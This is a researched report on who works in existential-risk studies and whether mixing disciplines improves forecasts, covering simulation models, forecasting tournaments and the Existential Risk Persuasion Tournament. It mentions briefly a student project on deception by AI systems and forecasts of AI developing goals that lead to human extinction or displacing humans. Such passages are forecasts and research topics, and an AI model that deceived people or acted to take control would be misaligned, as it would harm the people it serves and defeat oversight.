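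Neither Baum nor Denkenberger is a philosopher. Baum (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists degrees in optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering, followed by a doctorate in geography. The dissertation was about discounting in climate assessment, or how much less a future cost should count than a present one, a question economists have argued about for decades. In 2011, a year before completing the doctorate, Baum co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank whose advisers include a specialist in terrorism and homeland security. Denkenberger is an engineer whose doctoral work concerned a new kind of heat exchanger, according to *David Denkenberger*, a University of Alaska Fairbanks (UAF) staff page. Denkenberger's organisation, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies how to produce food if smoke or volcanic ash blocks the sun.

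Only three of the 25 are philosophers: Bostrom (fourth), Émile Torres (sixth) and John Leslie (sixteenth). Six trained or made their careers in geography, planning, international relations, law or economics, among them Baum, Kemp and Hin-Yan Liu, one of the legal scholars who anticipated parts of "Democratising Risk". Nearly all of the other 16 are natural scientists, engineers, mathematicians or computer scientists.

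The list is broader than the field, though. It includes climatologists who study nuclear winter, experts on asteroid craters, and Paul Ehrlich of *The Population Bomb*. Two of the six social scientists and lawyers, Graciela Chichilnisky and Richard Tol, are the only economists on the list, and they are better known for their work on climate change than as members of this community.

One forum reader objected that the data did not show the University of Louisville to be the fifth most productive organisation in the field, because its ranking came from a single prolific computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy. The same reader noted that the list leaves out Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher whose influential work on AI mostly appeared outside journals. FJehn agreed that the count does not cover research outside academia. It also gives more weight to people who publish often, and in the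 food-security cluster a small group of authors wrote most of the papers.

Ranking researchers by citations gives a very different list. Jehn and colleagues name Bostrom, Ord and Milan Ćirković as the most influential, because of Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, and Ord's *The Precipice*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), about the dangers of AI, has more citations than any of these. Ord is not among the 25 most published authors. Bostrom and Ord are philosophers, and Ćirković is an astrophysicist.

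A few philosophers wrote the foundational texts, and scientists and engineers wrote most of the papers that cite them. Jehn and colleagues think later authors often return to those texts for their definitions. That gives the founders some influence over what counts as a risk, which was Cremer and Kemp's main concern. But the influence may not extend far beyond the definitions. An engineer can quote Bostrom's definition and then write twenty pages on crop yields that don't depend on his ethics.

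### What the researchers studied

None of these lists covers the ordinary staff of the institutes. A commenter on the 2023 list went through staff pages and counted two women among 12 researchers at the Oxford institute and five among 28 at the Cambridge centre. Degrees could be counted the same way, but no such count seems to exist for either institute. Part of the difficulty, according to Sundaram and Mani, is that few organisations describe their work as research on existential risk, and much relevant work takes place in think tanks and research centres with other names.

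The best direct data on training come from a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the Oxford institute's main funder. It covered a selected group of people who were doing, or were interested in, work motivated by longtermism. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reported that 68 percent had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics at some level, counting biology and computer science but not economics. About 45 percent of Harvard undergraduates were taking such subjects in 2015. Of the respondents, 39 percent held a doctorate or were working on one, and 61 percent had studied at one of 15 leading universities. Relative to university size, graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were about twice as common as graduates of Oxford or Cambridge.

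That supports the part of the premise about technologists. The figure is a little less clear-cut than it looks, however, because a single science degree was enough to count. Ord, who studied computer science before turning to philosophy, would have qualified, as would a physicist who later took a doctorate in political science. At most 32 percent of the respondents had studied no technical subject, and that group included any philosophers, economists, lawyers and political scientists without technical training. The respondents were also fairly young, and some recruited or raised money for the movement, so they were not a sample of the field's researchers.

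Dullaghan (2019), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, analysed answers from effective altruists in general, 1,916 of whom gave one or more subjects of study. Computer science and mathematics were the most common, economics came third and philosophy fifth. A year earlier philosophy had been third, one response ahead of economics. Many of these people had nothing to do with research on extinction, and the survey reached mainly those who already followed the movement's websites and newsletters. Still, the movement that supplied much of the field's staff contained at least as many people who had studied economics as philosophy.

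Respondents to the 2019 survey had more in common in their ethics than in their degrees. Of these respondents, 80.7 percent identified with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Rose estimates that 60 to 70 percent had studied a scientific or technical subject, and the share for any single subject would be much smaller. If effective altruists make the same mistake about politics, their shared ethics is at least as plausible a cause as their training, and an economist who joined the movement may well have held the same ethical views.

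### The founders and the field in 2026

The premise is largely correct about the founders. Philosophers founded the Oxford institute and co-founded the Cambridge one with a programmer and an astrophysicist. The main exception is Baum's think tank, founded in 2011. The premise is also correct about the most cited texts, although people other than the two editors wrote most of the 2008 book.

A clear majority of the most published authors in existential-risk studies today have scientific or technical training, and a small minority are philosophers. The field has a modest number of social scientists, and newer subjects such as AI governance have brought in more. Economics is a common degree among effective altruists generally. A shortage of people who had studied economics is therefore a poor explanation for any economic misjudgements, unless those people had little say in the judgements.

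The next generation of researchers may come from a wider mix of disciplines. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) describes a summer programme at the University of Chicago that more than 100 students have attended since 2022. Their projects have included deterring a nuclear-capable Iran, monitoring wastewater for signs of a pandemic, nuclear winter, and deception by AI systems. The first students graduated from Cambridge's new master's degree in global risk and resilience in July 2026.

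By July 2025, however, a large part of the funding for global catastrophic risks was going to AI. When the bibliometric review came out that month, Jehn wrote that it felt "a bit like a requiem to the field". Every researcher on other risks whom Jehn had spoken to in the previous year or so was worried, and Denkenberger's alliance was already having to cut a large part of its programmes.

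## Whether mixing disciplines improves forecasts

A shortage of political scientists and economists in existential-risk studies would have harmed the field's forecasts only if a more varied group would have predicted better. Cremer and Kemp support the claim that varied groups predict better with a mathematical result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. That result is about searching for good solutions, and it isn't obvious how far it applies to forecasts. An arithmetical rule about averages and two large tests of how well experts predict politics and society are more directly relevant.

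### A team of searchers

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, considered an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for a hard job and finds them all capable. They compared hiring the twenty with the highest scores to hiring twenty at random, and concluded that the random group can do better because it is more diverse. They summarised this result as "diversity trumps ability".

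They answered with a computer model in which the possible solutions to a problem are 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem-solver, or searcher, is a short list of step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. This searcher looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks four points ahead, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. A searcher's ability is the average value of its stopping points over all starting points.

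Searchers in a team take turns, each starting where the previous one got stuck. The team stops only when it reaches a point that no member can improve on.

A circle of eight points is enough to show why variety can help. Point 1 comes after point 8.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Suppose three searchers look for the highest value among eight points, and each moves only to a point worth more than its current one. Searcher A checks one point ahead, then two. B checks two ahead, then one, and C checks three ahead, then four. Starting at point 4, worth 50, A rejects point 5, worth 20, and moves to point 6, worth 80. It stops there because the next two points are worth only 40 and 60. B also gets stuck at point 6 because it checks the same distances, only in a different order. Working alone, C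 does worse. It moves from point 4 to point 8, worth 60, and stops, and if it starts at point 7, worth 40, it cannot move at all. Averaged over all eight starting points, B scores 90, A 87.5 and C 77.5.

An organisation that wanted the two best searchers would choose A and B, who get stuck at the same points, so the pair never averages more than B's 90. If C replaces either of them, the team reaches 100 from every starting point, because C's step of 3 leads from point 6 to point 1, and either A or B can move on from the two points where C gets stuck.

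In the full model, Hong and Page created a searcher for every ordered choice of three different step lengths from 1 to 12, which makes 1,320. Averaged over 50 trials, the ten best searchers scored 92.56 as a team, and ten picked at random scored 94.53. With step lengths up to 20, the scores were 93.52 and 96.08, respectively. With teams of twenty and the original step lengths, the random team's lead shrank to about one point, because a larger team of top scorers is itself more varied.

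The searchers' abilities also differed very little. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best searcher scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3, so choosing a team at random barely lowered its members' ability. The result is about choosing among people who are all good at the task, and does not establish whether political scientists are good at forecasting politics.

### When the best team wins

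Hong and Page also proved that a large enough team drawn at random from a big enough pool of searchers will beat an equally large team of the pool's top scorers. The theorem assumes that every searcher sometimes fails, that for any point other than the best, some searcher can find a better one, and that one searcher is better than all the others.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected to require that no two points have the same value. She illustrated why it is trivial with a die whose six faces stand for six searchers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a random team that includes all six, and such a team always finds the best point. Ten thousand rolls will produce well over fifty copies of the best searcher, so the best fifty are all copies of it. That searcher sometimes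 gets stuck, and its copies get stuck with it, so the random team does better.

The theorem doesn't apply to a research field, because no organisation can hire fifty copies of one applicant, and even philosophers with similar training differ from one another. Thompson illustrated the difference between copies and people with house painting, where ten copies of a computer program would paint the same wall ten times, but ten people would divide up the work.

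Thompson also reran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams, and Thompson concluded that randomness, not diversity, had produced the original result. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, the philosopher Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found the opposite, with teams that repeated as few step lengths as possible beating random teams at every setting shown.

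The disagreement probably comes from how the studies measured diversity. Hong and Page's measure compares two lists position by position, so it counts searchers A and B in the example above as completely different, even though they get stuck at the same points. Grim and colleagues looked at which step lengths a team's members had among them. A field could similarly overestimate its diversity if it hired people with different degrees who all asked the same questions.

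Grim and colleagues first confirmed the original result, with nine random searchers beating the nine best in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs. Their main finding was that the circle leaves little room for skill, because its values are random and the value at one point doesn't help predict the values near it. A searcher's score on one random circle had a correlation of only 0.16 with its score on another, where 1 would mean that scores carried over perfectly, so the "best" searchers were mostly lucky.

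Grim and colleagues then smoothed the circle by placing random values further apart and joining them with slopes. Even slight smoothing raised the correlation to 0.89, so some searchers were now reliably better than others. The nine best searchers beat the nine random searchers once the random values were at least about four points apart. Their lead was small, for example 0.760 against 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the values were about six points apart.

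Random teams regained the lead when the searchers could use a wider range of step lengths. When all the members searched at once and then restarted from the best point any of them had found, mixed teams did best. On smoother circles, the strongest teams of nine had three or four top scorers, with the other members chosen at random. If a research field worked like this model, it would do better to add some outsiders to its experts than to replace the experts with outsiders.

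It is doubtful whether any research field works like Hong and Page's simulations. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) repeated and analysed them in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show whether or when it does.

The model also assumes immediate feedback and agreement. A searcher sees the value of a better point as soon as it looks there, and the rest of the team always accepts the improvement. A forecaster who raises a probability from 10 to 20 percent gets no such signal until the event happens or fails to happen, and for human extinction the signal never comes. Listing dangers is closer to the model, because colleagues can assess a newly suggested danger on its merits, though they may still not take it up, as the slow reception of the 2018 paper on "boring apocalypses" suggests.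 Hong and Page themselves warned that people from different backgrounds often have more conflict and more trouble communicating, which their model leaves out.

### Averaging forecasts

Diversity has a better-established role when a group estimates a number. According to the review of earlier research in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more than individual ability in such estimates, while ability tends to matter more in difficult technical problems. Page's *Making the Difference* also extended the case for diversity from problem-solving to prediction. Diversity helps with estimates because of an identity, an equation that is true for any numbers, which Page popularised as the diversity prediction theorem.

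Suppose several people forecast the same number. Let T be the true value, F one person's forecast and M the average of all the forecasts. Each person's error can be split into two parts, the distance from the average and the average's own error:

F − T = (F − M) + (M − T)

Squaring both sides gives:

(F − T)² = (F − M)² + 2(F − M)(M − T) + (M − T)²

Now take the average over everyone in the group. The middle term disappears, because forecasts above M exactly balance forecasts below it and M − T is the same for everybody. Moving the remaining terms around leaves the identity:

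crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the forecasts

Here the crowd's squared error is (M − T)², and the spread is the average of (F − M)².

For example, three researchers forecast the percentage of adults who will accept a new vaccine within a year, and the true figure turns out to be 50%. The table shows what happens when one of two newcomers replaces the third researcher.

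| Group | Forecasts | Average forecast | Average individual squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 56, 59, 62 | 59 | 87 | 6 | 81 |
| Newcomer who forecasts 38 | 56, 59, 38 | 51 | 87 | 86 | 1 |
| Newcomer who forecasts 89 | 56, 59, 89 | 68 | 546 | 222 | 324 |

The original three all guess too high, so averaging their forecasts hardly helps. Replacing one of them with the newcomer who forecasts 38 brings the group's average to within one point of the truth, because the newcomer is as far off as the person who left but in the opposite direction. Adding the newcomer who forecasts 89 instead makes the group's forecast worse. In squared points, the spread of forecasts rises by 216, but the average individual error rises by 459. The group's average is then 18 points off, while its best member is only 6 points off.

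A new member therefore improves the average forecast only if the spread grows by more than the average individual error does. This identity holds for any set of forecasts, so it is not in itself evidence for hiring economists. The case for hiring them depends on whether they are roughly as accurate as the existing members and tend to be wrong in different directions. Shared funders and values might lead them to make similar errors instead.

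Most forecasts about existential risk are probabilities, which are scored against 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On a single question, all forecasters' errors therefore go in the same direction, so they can't cancel out and the average can't beat the best individual. Over several questions, it can. Suppose an economist gives a banking crisis a 90 percent chance and an epidemic 40 percent, while a virologist gives the crisis 40 percent and the epidemic 90 percent. If both events happen, each forecaster has an average squared error of 0.185. Their averaged forecast is 65 percent for both events, and its squared error is 0.1225.

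Trusting the economist on banks and the virologist on epidemics would have reduced the error to 0.01. A mixed group gains most when its members know whom to trust on each subject, which is possible only if specialists are better forecasters in their own fields.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this for politics in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 82,000 forecasts over roughly two decades from 284 people who earned a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. The experts typically gave probabilities that things would stay much as they were, change in one direction, or change in the other, and Tetlock later compared these probabilities with events.

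Tetlock also compared the experts with dilettantes, random guesses and formulas that extended past trends. Grim and colleagues report that he found few signs that expertise improved forecasts. Some experts were more accurate than others, but their professions explained little of the variation. Economists, political scientists, historians and journalists were about equally accurate, and a doctorate or access to classified information made little difference.

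Tetlock did find a difference in style of thinking. "Foxes", who followed many leads and criticised their own ideas, forecast measurably better than "hedgehogs", who tried to stretch one big idea to cover each new case. This finding fits Cremer and Kemp's complaint about a shared outlook better than the complaint about disciplines. If the techno-utopian approach worked as one big idea, the researchers who held it might have forecast poorly whatever they had studied. But nobody tested the founders of existential-risk studies in this way, and classifying them after a forecast has failed could be biased by hindsight.

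Tetlock's results weaken the simplest version of the critique. If professional students of politics barely beat simple rules at predicting politics, adding one or two of them at Oxford in 2005 would probably not have produced much better forecasts. However, mixing disciplines can still improve forecasts when their members are equally accurate. If an economist is as accurate as a historian, replacing one historian with an economist doesn't raise the average individual error, and any difference in the direction of their mistakes improves the combined forecast. Tetlock compared professions separately, so his results cannot show how large that improvement would be.

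### Social scientists against simple statistics

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments held during the COVID-19 pandemic. The psychologist Igor Grossmann led the project, and some of the teams mixed disciplines. Teams forecast monthly values of up to twelve measures of American society, covering life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and several kinds of bias about race and gender.

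For the first tournament, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and made 359 forecasts covering May 2020 to April 2021. For the second, 120 teams received six more months of data and made 546 forecasts for the remaining half-year. The organisers also gave the original data to 802 members of the American public, and compared the scientists' forecasts with those of three simple statistical methods. One predicted the historical average, another let the latest value drift at random, and the third extended a straight line through the past data.

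Overall, the social scientists were no more accurate than the public in the first tournament, though they did significantly better on four of the twelve measures: life satisfaction, polarisation, and two measures of bias about women and careers. They clearly beat all three statistical methods on only one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second. On polarisation in the second tournament, the straight-line forecast had about half the scientists' error.

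Political measures were among the hardest to forecast, although the data on party support came from reputable national polls and were among the most reliable in the study. Life satisfaction, negative feelings on social media and bias against African Americans were also hard to forecast. The results for political measures give some support to the possibility that politics is hard for everyone to forecast.

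In the first tournament, forecasts that used past data beat the public's, while those based only on theory or intuition did not. Teams did better if a member had published on the subject or had entered forecasting tournaments before. Simpler statistical methods beat more complicated ones. The scientists' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

The paper's abstract also lists being interdisciplinary among the characteristics of more accurate teams. This is the most direct evidence for the critics in this research, but it is weak. Only two factors had a more than negligible effect, the simplicity of the statistical method and previous experience of forecasting tournaments. All the characteristics of the teams and their methods together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. The teams also chose their own members, and researchers who seek out colleagues from other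 fields may differ in other ways that help, such as a willingness to check their ideas against data.

Luck also seems to have played a part, since only one of the first tournament's top teams was among the winners of the second. The scientists may have done better in a normal year. The organisers suggest that theories developed in a fairly stable period may fail in a once-in-a-century health crisis. That defence is less useful to critics of existential-risk studies, who want social scientists involved because they might understand how societies behave in a catastrophe.

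A parallel study of psychologists' predictions about society had similarly disappointing results. In PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023), one of the researchers stressed that psychologists were more aware than others of how uncertain such predictions are. This awareness could be useful in existential-risk studies, where the best-known probabilities are individual judgements.

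The tournaments do not settle the question for political science or economics. The organisers sought participants from computational modelling, social psychology, the study of judgement and data science. The questions were about average American attitudes from month to month, not whether a government would honour a treaty or a company would collapse. Those events are rarer, and human extinction has no past cases from which to draw a trend.

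Past data therefore gives little advantage in forecasting existential risks, so newcomers to the field could mainly contribute knowledge of the topic and practice at forecasting. A 2022 tournament on existential risk included both domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-term questions.

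## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast how humanity might end and tried to change each other's minds. Some were domain experts, who study or work on a particular risk, and the rest were superforecasters.

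### The participants and the four stages

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. Some accounts swap these numbers, but they must be wrong, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction by AI. The superforecasters had proved themselves in Tetlock's earlier work by forecasting events such as foreign elections, gold prices and protests, so their skill is largely in politics and economics, the subjects that existential-risk studies supposedly neglected.

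Two analysts classified the experts by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Among those who answered the extinction questions, 29 specialised in AI, 14 in nuclear weapons and 15 in existential risk generally. The experts were closer to the field than a random sample of their professions would have been. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9 percent of the superforecasters, according to reader comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The dropout rate was 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters, according to the same discussion. The superforecasters were also self-selected. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger said that three superforecasters had declined to take part because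 they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers.

Karger and Tetlock had proposed the project in 2021, after Ord's *The Precipice* and the outbreak of COVID-19. Nobody had yet asked a large group of specialists the same carefully defined questions about existential risks. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, which ran to three pages for some questions.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words, and voted on whose explanations had been most useful. The winners received cash prizes.

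Participants all forecast the chance of extinction and of catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. They also each answered 45 randomly selected shorter-run questions, on subjects from the cost of training an AI system to the future of democracy. The institute's total of 172 questions presumably counts each deadline separately.

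Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants predicted what other participants would say, and closer guesses earned better scores. Suppose a superforecaster guesses that the experts' median estimate of some risk will be 5 percent, and the median turns out to be 6 percent. That guess scores well whatever the real risk is. The hope is that people who understand how others reason also understand the world better. Some evidence suggests that good reciprocal scorers are accurate about the near future, but nobody knows whether that extends to 2100.

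### What the two groups expected by 2100

The table shows each group's median forecast. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that risk.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
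| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about the same |

The two groups agreed on asteroids and other natural hazards, which have a long record of past events. They disagreed most about AI, which has no such record. Experts were not more pessimistic about everything, so general pessimism does not explain their higher figures for AI and nuclear war.

The groups' forecasts were also closer for catastrophe than for extinction. The experts' figures imply that about three in ten catastrophes would kill everyone, compared with about one in nine for the superforecasters. The difference comes partly from different judgements about how well societies survive and recover after losing a tenth or more of their people. Cremer and Kemp had argued that nobody knows enough to judge this.

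AI specialists were considerably less worried about AI than Ord, who put the risk at 10 percent, although his figure covers all existential catastrophes and not only extinction. Nuclear specialists were more worried about nuclear war than he was. They put the risk of extinction alone at 0.5 percent, five times his figure for all existential catastrophes caused directly by nuclear weapons.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes that the main tournament had no question about extinction from pathogens because of concerns about spreading dangerous information. Superforecasters separately put the risk from engineered pathogens at 0.01 percent, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord had ranked the two hazards in the opposite order in *The Precipice*, rating engineered pandemics roughly 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

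Estimates varied enormously within the groups behind these medians. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The general existential-risk specialists agreed with one another more than any other group did, although even their answers for 2100 varied by a factor of ten to a hundred. The data cannot show whether they agreed because of knowledge or because they had read the same few books and shared an outlook.

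The wording of the question may also affect the estimates. In a separate test, members of the public who answered in percentages put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. When the organisers asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the estimate was about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the wording would sway experts and superforecasters less. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could lower an estimate from 3 percent to a small fraction of 1 percent.

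### A disagreement about institutions

The AI experts and the superforecasters were fairly close on how fast AI itself would improve. The experts expected a system with a long list of advanced abilities by 2046, and the superforecasters by 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about what AI would do to the economy. The experts saw a 25 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters put the chance at 2 to 3 percent. Output normally grows by about 3 percent a year. Someone can expect very capable AI and still doubt that firms and governments will adopt it that quickly.

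Karger found that the strongest disagreement about risk had a similar source. The less worried participants were more confident that regulation or collective action would keep people from using dangerous systems. They also expected technical progress to slow down sooner and thought it would be easier to make AI follow human values. So the gap between 3 percent and 0.38 percent comes partly from different expectations about how governments and companies will behave. That supports the critics' view that an estimate of extinction risk contains a political forecast, often an unstated one, but it does not show whose political forecast is better.

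Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. Those who commented on the announcement blamed slow, mostly anonymous comment threads and the effort of reading hastily written notes. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime.

The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The institute found the 11 concerned participants, all domain experts, through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, and by the end they could summarise each other's arguments well. The institute reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while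 the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best would close only about one percentage point of a gap of more than 20. Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental tasks. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI, such as a large fall in population or well-being, at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

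The institute listed four sources of this gap: the speed of AI progress, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. Karger said that the concerned group would change its estimates considerably depending on whether two major powers went to war by 2030, because a war might push governments into a race to build AI. The concerned group, whose outlook was closest to the field's usual one, therefore didn't treat AI as a purely technical danger.

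The two sides also viewed history differently. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. It also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. The institute suggested studying whether professional training or personality explains that trust. The experiment was too small to answer this report's similar question about disciplines, and the organisers had picked the participants because they disagreed.

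Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament. People may look for evidence that confirms their views, particularly when no result will soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others would be. Both findings fit this explanation. The forecasts would also make sense if AI were going to be harmless for a while and then become very dangerous, but that wouldn't explain why the believers misjudged other people's opinions.

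### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared those answers with the forecasts from 2022.

The biggest surprises were in AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four tests. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts. The last test is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems achieved gold-medal performance in July 2025.

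| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are the probabilities of a result at least as good as the one achieved, an unbiased forecaster should average about 50 percent over many such questions, because results would beat expectations about as often as they fell short. Both groups averaged well below that, and the superforecasters were much further below. But the four AI tests provide less evidence than four independent questions would, because they all depend on how quickly large AI models improved. Anyone who underestimated that would be wrong about all four.

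The superforecasters also seem to have been further off on the cost of training AI. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was about $65 million. Karger, speaking before the end of 2024, expected both figures to prove too low. Participants had made their final forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT and the surge of public interest and investment that followed.

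Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and here the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both areas, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from general confidence in technology, not just from knowing more about AI. Six results are too few to separate these causes. The experts may also have misjudged the economics of climate technology. Construction of carbon-capture plants depends heavily on who will pay for them, and the price of hydrogen depends on electricity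 prices and market size. That would fit the charge of weak economic judgement, but the superforecasters, despite their record on economic questions, made the same mistake on a smaller scale.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups clearly beat educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

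But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, as expected from averaging. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extension. Social scientists in the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments also had trouble beating simple methods, so the problem isn't limited to people who worry about extinction.

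The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between participants' short-run scores and their estimates of each risk by 2100 were all close to zero. People who expected disaster and people who didn't had often made similar forecasts for the next few years, so the early results could hardly favour either group. Within this tournament, a correct forecast about the Olympiad is therefore no evidence that the same person's extinction estimate is accurate.

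### Why the tournament cannot settle the charge

If the techno-centric pattern holds, people in the field should judge technical developments well and political, institutional and economic ones badly. The tournament results count against the first half of that prediction. The experts underestimated AI progress and expected too much of climate technology. They did better than superforecasters on AI, but on average they gave only a 24.6 percent probability to the AI outcomes that occurred.

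The second half of the charge remains almost untested. The institute describes the resolved questions as covering bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons, AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress. None of these categories is politics or economics as such, though the answers required some political and economic judgement, since weapons depend on decisions by states and energy depends on prices. A test of the charge would need a proper sample of questions about elections, regulation, recessions and the conduct of companies, which the 38 questions do not contain.

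The tournament also grouped people by the risk they studied, not by discipline. A nuclear specialist might be a physicist or a political scientist, and an AI specialist might be a computer scientist or an economist. Comparing experts with superforecasters therefore shows something about the value of immersion in a subject, and perhaps about the effect of moving in effective altruist circles. It would not show whether economists forecast better than philosophers, even if every resolved question had concerned politics.

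The superforecasters had a proven record on geopolitical and economic questions, yet they misjudged AI more badly than the experts did. Their skill at forecasting politics evidently didn't transfer to a fast-changing technology. This is indirect evidence that adding such forecasters to the field might have improved its political forecasts but might also have made its AI forecasts worse.

Better questions will resolve in 2030. They cover the share of people in rich countries who work or seek work, American spending on computer research, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. Participants also forecast the number of declared international health emergencies that would kill at least 10,000 people by then, and both groups expected about two. One question depends on whether Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human-level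 abilities, exists by 2030. The experts gave that a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

### Economists and computer scientists on the same panel

The institute's newer work does sort people by profession. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, set up monthly surveys that ask experts and the public to forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The surveys are due to run until 2028.

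More than half of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science and medicine, were economists (60) or research staff at policy think tanks (97). The rest were computer scientists (63) and people from industry (57). The wave also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a later wave, which asked how the use of AI in AI research would affect hiring and infrastructure at technology companies. These questions are closer to economics than most of the 2022 tournament questions that have resolved.

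According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040. They disagreed widely about how quickly those effects would come, but the differences between the four professional groups were statistically small. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected somewhat slower progress.

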